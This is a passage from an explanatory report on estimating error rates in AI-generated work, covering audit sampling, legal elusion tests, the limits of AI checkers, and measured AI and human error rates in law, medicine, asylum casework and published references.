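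The firm then has to reweight the results, because complex contracts make up half the sample but only a tenth of the work. Suppose the reviewers find material errors of any kind in 12 of the 100 complex summaries and two of the 100 routine ones. That is 14 errors in 200 checks, or 7%, but the firm's overall rate is

(0.1 × 12%) + (0.9 × 2%) = 3%.

The estimate of the overall rate is slightly less precise than one from a simple random sample, because only 100 checks cover the 9,000 routine contracts. But the firm learns that the error rate is about six times as high for clients with complex contracts.

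The firm must be able to sort every contract before the audit, for instance by value or length. If it guesses wrong about where the serious errors are, reweighting still gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, but the extra checks on complex contracts will find few of them.

### Looking at the results too early

An auditor who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will underestimate the error rate. Suppose the firm will approve its tool if fewer than 2% of the sampled summaries are faulty, and the true rate is 3%. If it checks 200 summaries and calculates the rate only at the end, it will wrongly approve the tool about 15% of the time. If it also calculates the rate after 50, 100 and 150 summaries, and stops as soon as the rate is below 2%, that rises to about 35%.

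Much of the difference comes from the first look, because 50 summaries have a 22% chance of containing no errors. The extra looks would do no harm if the firm always finished the 200 checks and used only the final count. Discarding a disappointing sample and drawing another has the same effect as stopping early, so the firm should fix the sample size in advance and record every audit it starts. Statistical methods designed for repeated looks require stronger evidence at each one. When a firm can safely reduce its routine checking also depends on the consequences of errors.

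### How lawyers test what a search missed

American litigators already use sampling like this. Each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents, which can mean searching millions of emails. In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those labels to predict which of the others are relevant. The lawyers read the documents most likely to be relevant and eventually stop, leaving the rest unread in a discard pile. A federal court in New York endorsed computer-assisted review in 2012, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026).

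The main measure of success is recall, the equivalent of a catch rate. It is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Lawyers are bad at estimating it. Roitblat, in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, describes Blair and Maron's 1985 study of a lawsuit about a train that failed to stop at the end of the line. The lawyers searched about 40,000 documents and thought they had found more than 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found about 20%. They had not anticipated all the words people used for the crash, which one side called "the unfortunate incident".

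Roitblat's 2007 article proposed what it called a new measure, elusion, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Estimating recall to within three percentage points, at 98% confidence, would take a random sample containing 1,508 relevant documents. If one document in 100 is relevant, lawyers would have to read about 150,000 to find that many. To test elusion, they read a much smaller random sample from the discard pile. Roitblat borrowed a rule from factory quality control called "accept on zero", under which the search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents. A clean sample of 194 shows, at 98% confidence, that less than 2% of the pile is relevant. The calculation is the same as for the firm's clean sample, but with 0.02 in place of 0.05.

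If the sample does contain a relevant document, the lawyers improve the search and draw a new sample. In a footnote, Roitblat acknowledges that repeated sampling adds a small chance of error. If the changes don't help and 2% of the pile is still relevant, each new sample has about a 2% chance of containing no relevant documents, so the chance that at least one of five samples passes is nearly 10%.

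Courts have since applied the test to ordinary keyword searches as well. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, in which the court found the test a reasonable and proportionate way to look for documents the keywords had missed.

#### Two documents out of 2,397

In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent dispute in Illinois, Deal Genius searched its emails by keyword, then read a random sample of 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had discarded and found two relevant ones. In a 2023 order, Favro, the court's special master, put the elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) at 0.08%. By then the discard pile had grown to 662,502 documents, so he estimated that it still held about 530 relevant ones.

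With a count of only two, the Wilson interval runs from about 150 to 2,000 missed documents. The sample size came from a common convention in the field, which aims for a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the profession's attachment to one such sample size, 2,399, an "odd fixation". A two-point margin is imprecise for this pile, because two per cent of it is more than 13,000 documents.

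O2COOL then asked for one more keyword search of the pile, which found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro wrote that this raised questions about the reliability of the test and that the 0.08% might be "misleading". But a random sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of including any of the 28, so their absence does not show that the sample was faulty. Random sampling is a poor way to find particular documents. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another targeted search, which had produced only 18 new documents, or 50 with the rest of their email families.

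He also noted that a low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. If 600 relevant documents remain in a pile of 600,000, the elusion rate is 0.1%. A review that had found 5,400 relevant documents would have 90% recall, but one that had found 200 would have 25%.

#### Errors outside the discard pile

Critics' more serious objection is that an elusion test assumes the human reviewers made no mistakes. The test samples only unread documents, so it cannot detect a relevant document that a reviewer read and marked irrelevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for e-discovery specialists, illustrates this with a hypothetical review of five million documents.

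| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

If the lawyers sampled only the last group, they would assume that all 250,000 documents marked relevant were relevant and that they had missed 80,000. Their recall would appear to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. The full stratified sample shows that they found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%. The author, Douglas Forrest, works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. His example assumes that 40% of the documents reviewers marked irrelevant were actually relevant.

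A real comparison in June 2026 found a similar gap. The law firm Redgrave had a team of 24 people use TAR on 45,004 documents from a public archive about opioids. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the team's elusion test indicated it had found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without knowing how the team had classified them, and by that measure the team's recall was 64%.

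The 64% recall figure is uncertain because the expert marked only 73 of the 1,000 documents as relevant, and recall depends on those 73 alone. Its 95% interval runs from about 53% to 74%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of hiding this problem by quoting a margin of error for the whole sample as if it applied to recall. The expert was also an imperfect standard. After seeing an AI's reasoning, he changed his mind about ten documents he had marked irrelevant, though the AI may have persuaded him wrongly. Even so, the whole interval is far below 100%.

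Some courts now require the fuller sample. In a 2018 case about chicken prices, the court ordered a sample of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 unread. An expert reviews them blind, and according to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, the rule applies even if people read every document. In April 2025 a New Jersey judge ordered the pharmacy benefit manager Express Scripts to follow the same method, after it had proposed leaving out documents that had gone through quality control. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that she accepted the company's target of at least 70% recall as reasonable at that stage. The method is still not settled. In another case, a *Joint Status Report* (2026) lists how to validate technology-assisted review (TAR) among the issues in dispute that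 summer.

The summaries that the contracts firm's reviewers passed as sound are its equivalent of the discard pile. By having someone reread a random sample of them, the firm can estimate how many errors escaped, but that person should not know that a colleague has already approved them. To estimate the catch rate, the firm also needs to sample the summaries its reviewers flagged, since some of those will be false alarms. Cameron points out that the Redgrave study tested only yes-or-no labels, and that nothing comparable exists for AI-written summaries or chronologies. The firm can use the same arithmetic only because its review standard requires a yes-or-no judgment on each summary.

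### What the checks cost

Auditing a summary takes longer than ordinary review because the auditor must read the contract closely enough to find omissions. If that takes an hour, 200 checks take 200 hours, and a second reading of 100 of them brings the total to 300. This adds 12% to the firm's ordinary review, which takes 2,500 hours a year at 15 minutes a summary. Auditing all 10,000 summaries would take 10,000 hours, even with only one reader for each.

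The objection is stronger when a firm needs to prove a very low error rate. At an hour each, 2,995 clean checks would take longer than a year of ordinary review. About 2,590 would be enough if the firm only wanted to know about this year's 10,000 summaries, because the sample would be a substantial part of the total, but few firms could do that many either. A firm that can do only 299 checks can claim an error rate below 1% if they are all clean, but it should not claim a lower rate than that.

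AI also makes sampling look slower by shortening the work itself. Redgrave LLP compared its 24-person team, which took 1,123 hours, with a generative AI workflow that took 18 hours of one lawyer's time. If the expert spent three minutes on each of the 1,000 sampled documents, the sample took 50 hours. That is less than 5% of the team's time but nearly three times the lawyer's. An AI checker could read all 10,000 of the firm's summaries for much less money, but it would also make mistakes, so people would still have to check a sample to correct its error count.

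## Can another AI system do the checking?

An AI checker is an AI system that looks for errors in its own output or another AI system's. Firms want AI checkers mainly because human review takes so long. Brightmine's *AI mistrust costing businesses £29bn* cites a survey by the technology company UnlikelyAI in which staff spent two and a half hours a week verifying or redoing AI results.

Woollacott's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (2026) describes GWI research that found UK business leaders using one AI to fact-check another. Of those leaders, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. Databox surveyed more than 100 business users in June for *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026). In the previous 30 days, 37% had put the same question to a different AI, more than had used any other way of verifying an answer.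 Only 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data.

Databox also showed its respondents an AI-generated business summary with three errors in it. Those who recalculated from source data caught nearly three times as many errors as those who cross-checked with another AI. But the groups were small, and the people who recalculated may have been more careful anyway. Databox sells software that connects AI to a company's data, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

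A firm can give an AI checker three different jobs. The checker can look up a fact, such as whether a cited case exists or whether the figure £50,000 appears in a lease. It can judge whether a statement follows from its source, such as whether "the tenant can leave on six months' notice" fairly describes the break clause. It can also grade the overall quality of a summary, perhaps with a score out of ten. Anyone can confirm the result of a lookup, but a judgement about a source depends on the review standard, and an overall score may not show which error the checker found, if any.

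### Why a flag rate is not an error rate

Suppose the contracts firm's checker catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 3% of the summaries are faulty, a year's results look like this.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Checker passes | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The checker flags 7.25% of the summaries, more than twice the true error rate, and two in three of its flags are false alarms. It would flag 500 summaries even if none contained an error.

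If the firm knows the checker's catch rate and false alarm rate, it can work back to the true rate. The flag rate is the true rate times the catch rate, plus the share of sound summaries times the false alarm rate. Rearranging this gives

true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

= (7.25% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 3%.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

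People have to check a sample of summaries without seeing the checker's verdicts to measure its catch rate and false alarm rate. Suppose the firm uses its audit of 200 summaries, in which people found six faulty. The checker had flagged five of those six and ten of the 194 sound summaries. The 95% confidence intervals are 44% to 97% for the catch rate and 2.8% to 9.2% for the false alarm rate. The next table shows how much the estimated error rate depends on the false alarm rate if the flag rate is 7.25% and the catch rate is 80%.

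| False alarm rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 4% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 3.0% |
| 6% | 1.7% |
| 9.2% | Below zero |

A result below zero is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. The corrected rate also depends on the catch rate. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the corrected rate would be 5.8% if the catch rate were 44%, and 2.4% if it were 97%. The firm has run its checker on 10,000 summaries and still knows little more than it did from the 200 human checks, which alone gave a range of 1.4% to 6.4%.

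### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few human labels with many automated ones. It starts from the human count and uses the AI checker only to adjust for chance in which summaries were sampled.

1. The checker judges all 10,000 summaries and flags 7.25% of them.
2. People check a random 200 without seeing the checker's verdicts, and find that 3% are faulty.
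3. The firm looks up the checker's verdicts on the same 200 and finds that it flagged 15, or 7.5%.
4. The sample therefore contains slightly more flagged summaries than the year's work as a whole, so it probably contains slightly too many faulty ones. The firm lowers its estimate by the difference, from 3% to 2.75%.

As a formula, this is

estimate = human error rate in sample + weight × (flag rate in all outputs − flag rate in sample).

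The basic method uses a weight of 1. A checker that is too strict does not bias the estimate, because its extra flags raise both flag rates and cancel out. But false alarms add noise, and here there are so many that 200 human checks combined with the AI's would give an estimate only about as precise as 110 human checks alone.

A later version of the method calculates the best weight from the data. In this example the best weight is about a third, which gives an estimate of 2.9% and makes the 200 human checks worth about 260. If the checker's false alarm rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, the 200 checks would be worth about 560. A firm using a checker for measurement should therefore try to reduce the checker's false alarms, even if its catch rate is already good.

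The method treats the human verdicts as correct, so it cannot adjust for errors that people overlook. Its usual confidence interval is also unreliable with only six errors, for the same reason as the textbook interval.

### Looking up citations

Citations should suit an AI checker, because a case either exists or does not. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written descriptions of what courts had decided, most of them wrong. Several models checked 390 of these texts by searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. GPT-5 caught the largest share of errors, and Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, raised the fewest false alarms per error found.

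| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught: case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Caught: name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Caught: quotation has altered words | 95% | 72% |
| Caught: case does not support the claim | 83% | 66% |
| Caught: all errors | 84% | 63% |
| Share of flags that were right | 41% | 76% |

GPT-5 caught only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers for many cases are available only in commercial databases. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A better model would have the same problem unless it had access to a better database.

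The figures in the last row of the table would be worse for real briefs, because about a quarter of the citations in the full collection contained an error, far more than in a careful lawyer's brief. The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common errors are. When 3% of summaries are faulty, a third of the flags from the contracts firm's checker are right. If a quarter of the summaries were faulty, 84% of its flags would be right, with the same catch rate and false alarm rate.

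Many false alarms occurred because models treated a citation's absence from the database as proof that it was invented. The test texts included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 87 of them, GPT-5 flagged 33, and Claude flagged 14. The stronger models more often looked for the case elsewhere. Liu and colleagues contrast CourtListener's gaps with Canada, where the free database CanLII is generally complete for cases decided after 2001, so a recent case missing from it is much more likely to be fictitious.

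Full briefs would also be harder to check than these excerpts, which typically had two citations each. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the texts, sometimes because it repeated searches that had already failed. But it found more than ten mistakes by lawyers in the original briefs, such as misspelled case names, which the researchers had first counted as false alarms. A firm that measures its own checker should have someone recheck the false alarms before calculating the rate.

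Academic references are harder to check. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, wrong authors and sources they could not verify.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
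|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged 65% of the references when only 32% had problems. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags gave no useful information. The correction formula doesn't work for a tool like that, because it divides by the difference between the tool's catch rate and false alarm rate, which are almost equal.

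The tools misread references in PDFs, relied on incomplete records and searched too few databases. HalRef is designed for the paper format of one group of conferences, which may explain some of its false alarms. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document, so the ranking of the tools could easily change. Badalova and Mayr recommend screening references with the tools, then checking each flagged one by hand.

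### Judging a text against its source

AI checkers are fairly good at judging statements that appear in a text. In a study by Chung and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. But if errors were rare, a checker that passed every statement would also agree with clinicians most of the time.

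Omissions are much harder for AI checkers to detect. In their companion study, Fox and colleagues built pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs, the flawed note left out a fact established in the consultation, and in 202, it added or altered one. They tested eight simple checkers, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the answer was a score or a yes or no, and whether the model answered once or eight times. A checker earned a point for rating the flawed note below the sound one and half a point for rating them equally, so guessing would score 50%. The checkers scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% on omissions.

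The results were worse when the checker saw only one note, as it would in real use. Two of the designs flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. The best design that gave scores caught 8.3% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This is probably because an omission leaves nothing in the note for the model to examine. The researchers got better results by giving the checker a list of specific facts to look for. One AI call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes duplicates and unsupported facts from the list and grades the rest by severity. The checker then looks for each fact in the note and flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

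A program repeatedly rewrote a checker's prompt and tested the results. It produced a similar procedure in a single prompt, and that procedure worked once the model had enough room to reason.

| Method | Notes with omissions caught | Notes with critical omissions caught | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple checker that gives scores | 8.3% | not reported | 6.5% |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
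| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt cost about 4.6 cents a note, or $460 for 10,000 notes, and the separate steps cost about ten times as much. The flag from the separate steps is more useful because it shows which fact is missing, whereas the single prompt only gives a low score.

These results also show why an overall grade is a poor way to find errors. A checker given the list of facts but still asked for one score achieved only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. Averaging those verdicts lost much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. On a smaller set of notes, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any note with a missing critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same share of false alarms.

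Both methods missed nearly all the omissions in which the original note stated a fact twice and the flawed note stated it only once. The separate steps caught none of these 57 omissions, and the single prompt caught four. A lease summary that mentions the liability cap only under "Insurance" would pose the same problem.

The single prompt's false alarm rate did not hold for other notes either. The prompt flagged any note that scored below 10, which worked in the test because over 90% of the complete notes scored exactly 10. When the researchers ran it on real notes from the three commercial scribes, only 55.8% of the notes that their AI reviewers had cleared scored 10, so the same rule would have flagged the other 44%. Some of those may contain errors, since the reviewers were strict about what they counted as an error, but a firm can't use the false alarm rate from a published test in the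 correction formula.

Fox's company has a commercial interest in these results too, but its own production checker was among those that failed, scoring 52% on omissions. The simple checkers also had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers let one of them reason, its score on omissions rose from 57% to 67%, still below the 79% achieved by checking each fact separately on the same notes. More capable models may do better still.

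### Do different checkers make the same mistakes?

How much a second AI checker helps depends on whether it misses the same faulty summaries as the first. Suppose each checker catches 80% of the firm's 300 faulty summaries, and people look at everything that either one flags. Then 12 faulty summaries get past both checkers if their misses are independent, and 60 do if they always miss the same ones. A second checker can also add false alarms. If those are independent too, the number of sound summaries that people have to look at rises from 485 to about 946.

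Evidence from the omission study suggests that AI checkers miss many of the same errors. Asking the same model eight times instead of once raised the best simple design's score on omissions only from 58.5% to 63.4%. The weakness remained when the model came from another company. With the same prompts, two designs running on a Gemini model scored 95% and 96% on added or altered facts, but 55% and 68% on omissions.

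The two better methods' misses also overlapped. For 28 of the 112 consultations, neither method flagged any of the notes with omissions. If their misses had been independent, that would have happened for only about 17. The overlap is unsurprising, because both methods used the same underlying model and some omissions are harder to find than others. But a firm that multiplied the two miss rates together would have underestimated how many errors get past both methods.

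A second AI checker can help, although Databox argues that it is no check at all because it has the same training data and the same kinds of hallucination. One of the Gemini designs caught about 20% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged less than 4% of the complete ones, which none of the simple checkers in the main test managed. That design was also allowed to reason, so the improvement may not come from using another company's model. The firm has to measure what the pair catches together on its own human-checked sample.

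That sample should contain the drafting tool's real mistakes. Most of the catch rates above come from errors that researchers planted, often with the help of a different AI. If the firm's drafting tool misreads an unusual break clause, a checker with similar training may misread it in the same way and approve the summary. Planted errors cannot reveal this problem because they don't come from a misreading that the two tools share.

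### Which errors can a firm leave to automation?

Automation can settle a question on its own if the question is exact and the source is complete. For the contracts firm, an ordinary text search of the contract can confirm that a quoted clause appears word for word, or that a date, party or sum in the summary appears somewhere in the document. If the scan is legible, people need to look only at any items it doesn't find. The search can catch an invented figure, but it can't detect that a real one has been misplaced, such as a £50,000 tenant's deposit reported as the cap on the landlord's liability.

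For court citations, a match between the case name and the reference is good evidence that the case exists, so people can concentrate on the citations without a match. Someone still has to decide whether each case supports the argument. In the benchmark, GPT-5 missed about one in six citations to cases that didn't, and a single such error in a real filing can mislead a court.

For distorted meanings and omissions, the checker is useful only for prioritizing which summaries people should read. One in three of the summaries that the firm's checker flags is faulty, compared with about one in 155 of those it passes. At 15 minutes each, reading the 725 flagged summaries would take about 181 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for reading them all. But the other 60 faulty summaries would go out unread, so the firm would still need to sample those the checker passed.

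A flagged error is also corrected only if the reviewer recognises it. If reviewers still catch 60% of the errors they see, they will correct 144 of the 240 faulty summaries that were flagged, and 156 faulty ones will reach clients. If they had read all 10,000 summaries, only 120 faulty ones would have reached clients. To do as well with the checker, reviewers would need to catch 75% of the errors it flags. They might manage that if each flag marks the suspect clause, but probably not if it is only a low score.

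## What error rates have been measured, and how do people compare?

When researchers have tested AI and people on the same work, neither has consistently made fewer mistakes. AI products outscored lawyers on legal research questions in 2025, but clinicians outscored AI scribes at writing notes on simulated patients. Most published error rates come without a human rate for comparison, so they don't show whether AI has made the work better or worse.

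### Law

The most direct comparison with lawyers is in *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions and could use anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers blind, giving 50% of the marks for accuracy, 40% for citing valid and relevant sources, and 10% for presentation. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

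Answers could earn partial marks, so the lawyers' score of 69% doesn't mean that 31% of their answers were wrong. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products. They tended to write short answers, which Vals AI thinks may have lost marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer. They beat AI on four of the ten types of question, and seemed to have an advantage where the answer depended on context or judgement.

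Vals AI reports that the AI products won on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, they did so by an average of 9. Those margins would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but the headline scores put it only 5 to 9 points ahead, so Vals AI must have calculated the two differently. The choice of products may also favour AI, because vendors could withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private.

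*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) is a better source for an error rate per answer. It covers eight systems that search a set of laws before writing an answer, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models. All eight answered 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

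The best system, GPT-5 with a keyword search, got 1.5% of its claims about data protection wrong by this standard, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one wrong claim. The answers averaged 18 claims each, so if errors were independent, about 24% of answers would have contained one. On the civil code, the same system got 1.2% of its claims wrong, and 8.3% of its answers contained at least one wrong claim. The worst systems, which used a small open model, hallucinated in almost half their answers.

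Das and colleagues also report how many answers contained a claim that the evidence contradicted. For the best system on the civil code, this figure is 16.6%, twice the 8.3% reported for unsupported claims, which should include contradicted ones. The two figures can't be based on the same evidence, so we can't tell from them how many of the unsupported claims were false. No lawyers answered the questions, so there is no human baseline.

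Error rates also vary with the kind of source a model cites. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and court precedent that AI models mentioned in their exam answers. The annotator classed 66.9% of the mentions of precedents as hallucinations, compared with 14.8% for laws. The models did better when the prompt included the relevant laws.

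*From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews several tests of legal AI and notes that each measures a different task. In one, law professors compared AI's answers about contract law with other professors' answers and generally preferred AI's, but this preference doesn't show how often the answers were wrong. None of the studies tested drafting or summarising contracts, so the contracts firm can't use their results to estimate its own error rate.

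### Medicine

Medicine has more side-by-side comparisons than law, and their results conflict. Palm and colleagues studied an AI scribe made and sold by Suki, which took part in the study. The AI and a group of physicians wrote notes from the same 97 recorded visits from October 2024. Two clinicians reviewed each note without knowing where it came from, and reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

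The physicians' 20% rate is surprisingly high, and it may reflect the review standard as much as the physicians' performance. Reviewers answered only whether any inaccuracies were due to hallucinated content, and had to decide for themselves what that meant. The rate also comes from only five physicians, one for each specialty, who had not met the patients and worked from recordings and transcripts.

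The 11-point gap is less certain than it looks. Palm and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if there were no real difference. A simple calculation gives that value if all 194 reviews of each kind of note are treated as independent. But there were only 97 notes of each kind, and the two reviewers of a note usually agreed about hallucinations. If each note counts once, the p-value rises to about 0.08.

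The reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%, even though they found more hallucinations in the AI notes. They rated the AI notes as more thorough and better organised, but less accurate and too long.

In a larger comparison by the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former soldiers, clinicians wrote better notes than AI scribes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and 30 blinded raters scored the notes. The human notes scored higher in every case. Federal Practitioner, a publication for clinicians in US government service, reports that they also scored higher on all ten qualities rated, including accuracy and freedom from hallucination. The AI scribes did worst on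 the case of a patient with back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3.

The gap was wider in recordings made deliberately difficult by background noise or a speaker in a medical mask. The researchers' contracts did not allow them to interpret the results for individual products, so a hospital can't tell whether the best of the 11 scribes matched the clinicians. The clinicians also didn't have a waiting room full of patients, as they normally would.

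A smaller trial found the opposite, possibly because its clinicians wrote their notes under normal conditions. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient service, each pair covering the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, and the clinicians' ordinary notes averaged 34.6. Most of the AI notes' lead came from thoroughness and organisation. They scored slightly lower on accuracy, as AI notes did in the Suki study. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle the matter, but the trial did compare AI notes with the kind they would replace, which are those a busy clinician usually writes.

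Only one of these medical studies examined a large number of notes from everyday use. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Fox and colleagues followed 31 physicians who used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of the notes for errors, and the most common problem was accidental omission, in 18% of notes. They had been at the visits, so they knew what a note should contain, but they may have forgotten details by the time they assessed it. They did not assess notes written without AI.

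### Government, accounting and software

In 2024 the UK Home Office piloted an AI tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Caseworkers use these transcripts to help decide claims. Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

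The 9% is the share of summaries with errors, including omissions, which a hallucination rate leaves out. The Home Office doesn't say how many summaries the specialists checked or how serious an error had to be to count. If the contracts firm's tool had the same error rate, it would produce 900 faulty summaries a year instead of 300. But leases and asylum interviews are very different documents, and the pilot used a 2024 tool.

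The evaluation also found that caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster and made decisions of about the same quality as a comparison group. Both results apply only to summaries that the specialists had passed. The pilot did not test what happens when a caseworker relies on one of the 9% of summaries that were faulty. The Home Office also did not measure how often caseworkers miss or misremember something when they read a long transcript unaided.

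The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. When an MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers, the responsible minister replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). He said the approach to evaluating the tool was still "being set out", and did not give a newer error rate or mention specialists checking each summary first.

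Accounting firms are well placed to run evaluations like this one, but the six that the FRC reviewed did not formally monitor how their tools affected quality. Error rates from law and medicine are a poor substitute for measurements in accounting, because a wrong figure in a set of accounts can carry through to every total that depends on it, while errors in clinical notes and legal answers do not spread in this way.

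METR's study of code changes provides a human baseline for software. People did better than the AI models of 2025, though maintainers still rejected 32% of the human-written changes.

### False references in published papers

The largest body of evidence on AI errors in finished work concerns references to papers that do not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central (PMC). The first three hold preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and PMC holds biomedical journal articles.

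The researchers first searched for each reference's title in an index built from two scholarly databases and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to set aside references to non-academic sources and to correct titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for those on Google Scholar.

Many references that still had no match were real, such as papers in journals that the databases do not cover. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not count them all as invented. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so they took the earlier share as the normal rate of such problems and subtracted it:

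estimated share of hallucinated references = unmatched share now − unmatched share before AI.

By August 2025 this difference had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PMC, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social sciences and law. Together these were about 12,700 references that month, nearly two-thirds of them in PMC, where the researchers examined a random tenth of the papers. If the trends continued until December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

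These references are spread thinly over many papers. The share of papers with at least one rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection, but papers in which half the references had no match remained uncommon. Peer review removed few of the hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found 85.3% of the hallucinated references still there. arXiv moderators, who are not expected to audit reference lists, let through an estimated 78.8%.

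#### What the baseline method can attribute to AI

Subtracting a baseline shows how much more common unmatched references have become, but not which of them AI invented. Suppose 1.0% of references had no match before AI and 1.4% have none now. The method attributes the extra 0.4 points, or 29% of today's unmatched references, to AI.

The method also assumes that the normal rate would have stayed at 1.0%. Because the excess is so small, a modest change in that rate could halve it or increase it by half. If the rate would have risen to 1.2% anyway, perhaps because authors cited more work from obscure journals, AI accounts for only 0.2 points. If better reference software would have cut it to 0.8%, AI accounts for 0.6 points.

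Zhao and colleagues have other evidence that AI is the main cause. The rise appeared in all four collections, although they cover different subjects and record references in different ways. Within arXiv, it was larger in fields where the wording of abstracts suggested heavier use of AI, and in papers with more signs of AI writing. The steepest part of the rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers suggest that this was when authors began to use AI tools that search for literature as well as write.

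Their total is probably too low. They counted only titles that don't exist, which leaves out real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. They also accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This rule will accept more invented references as authors copy them from one another.

#### Counting fabricated references one by one

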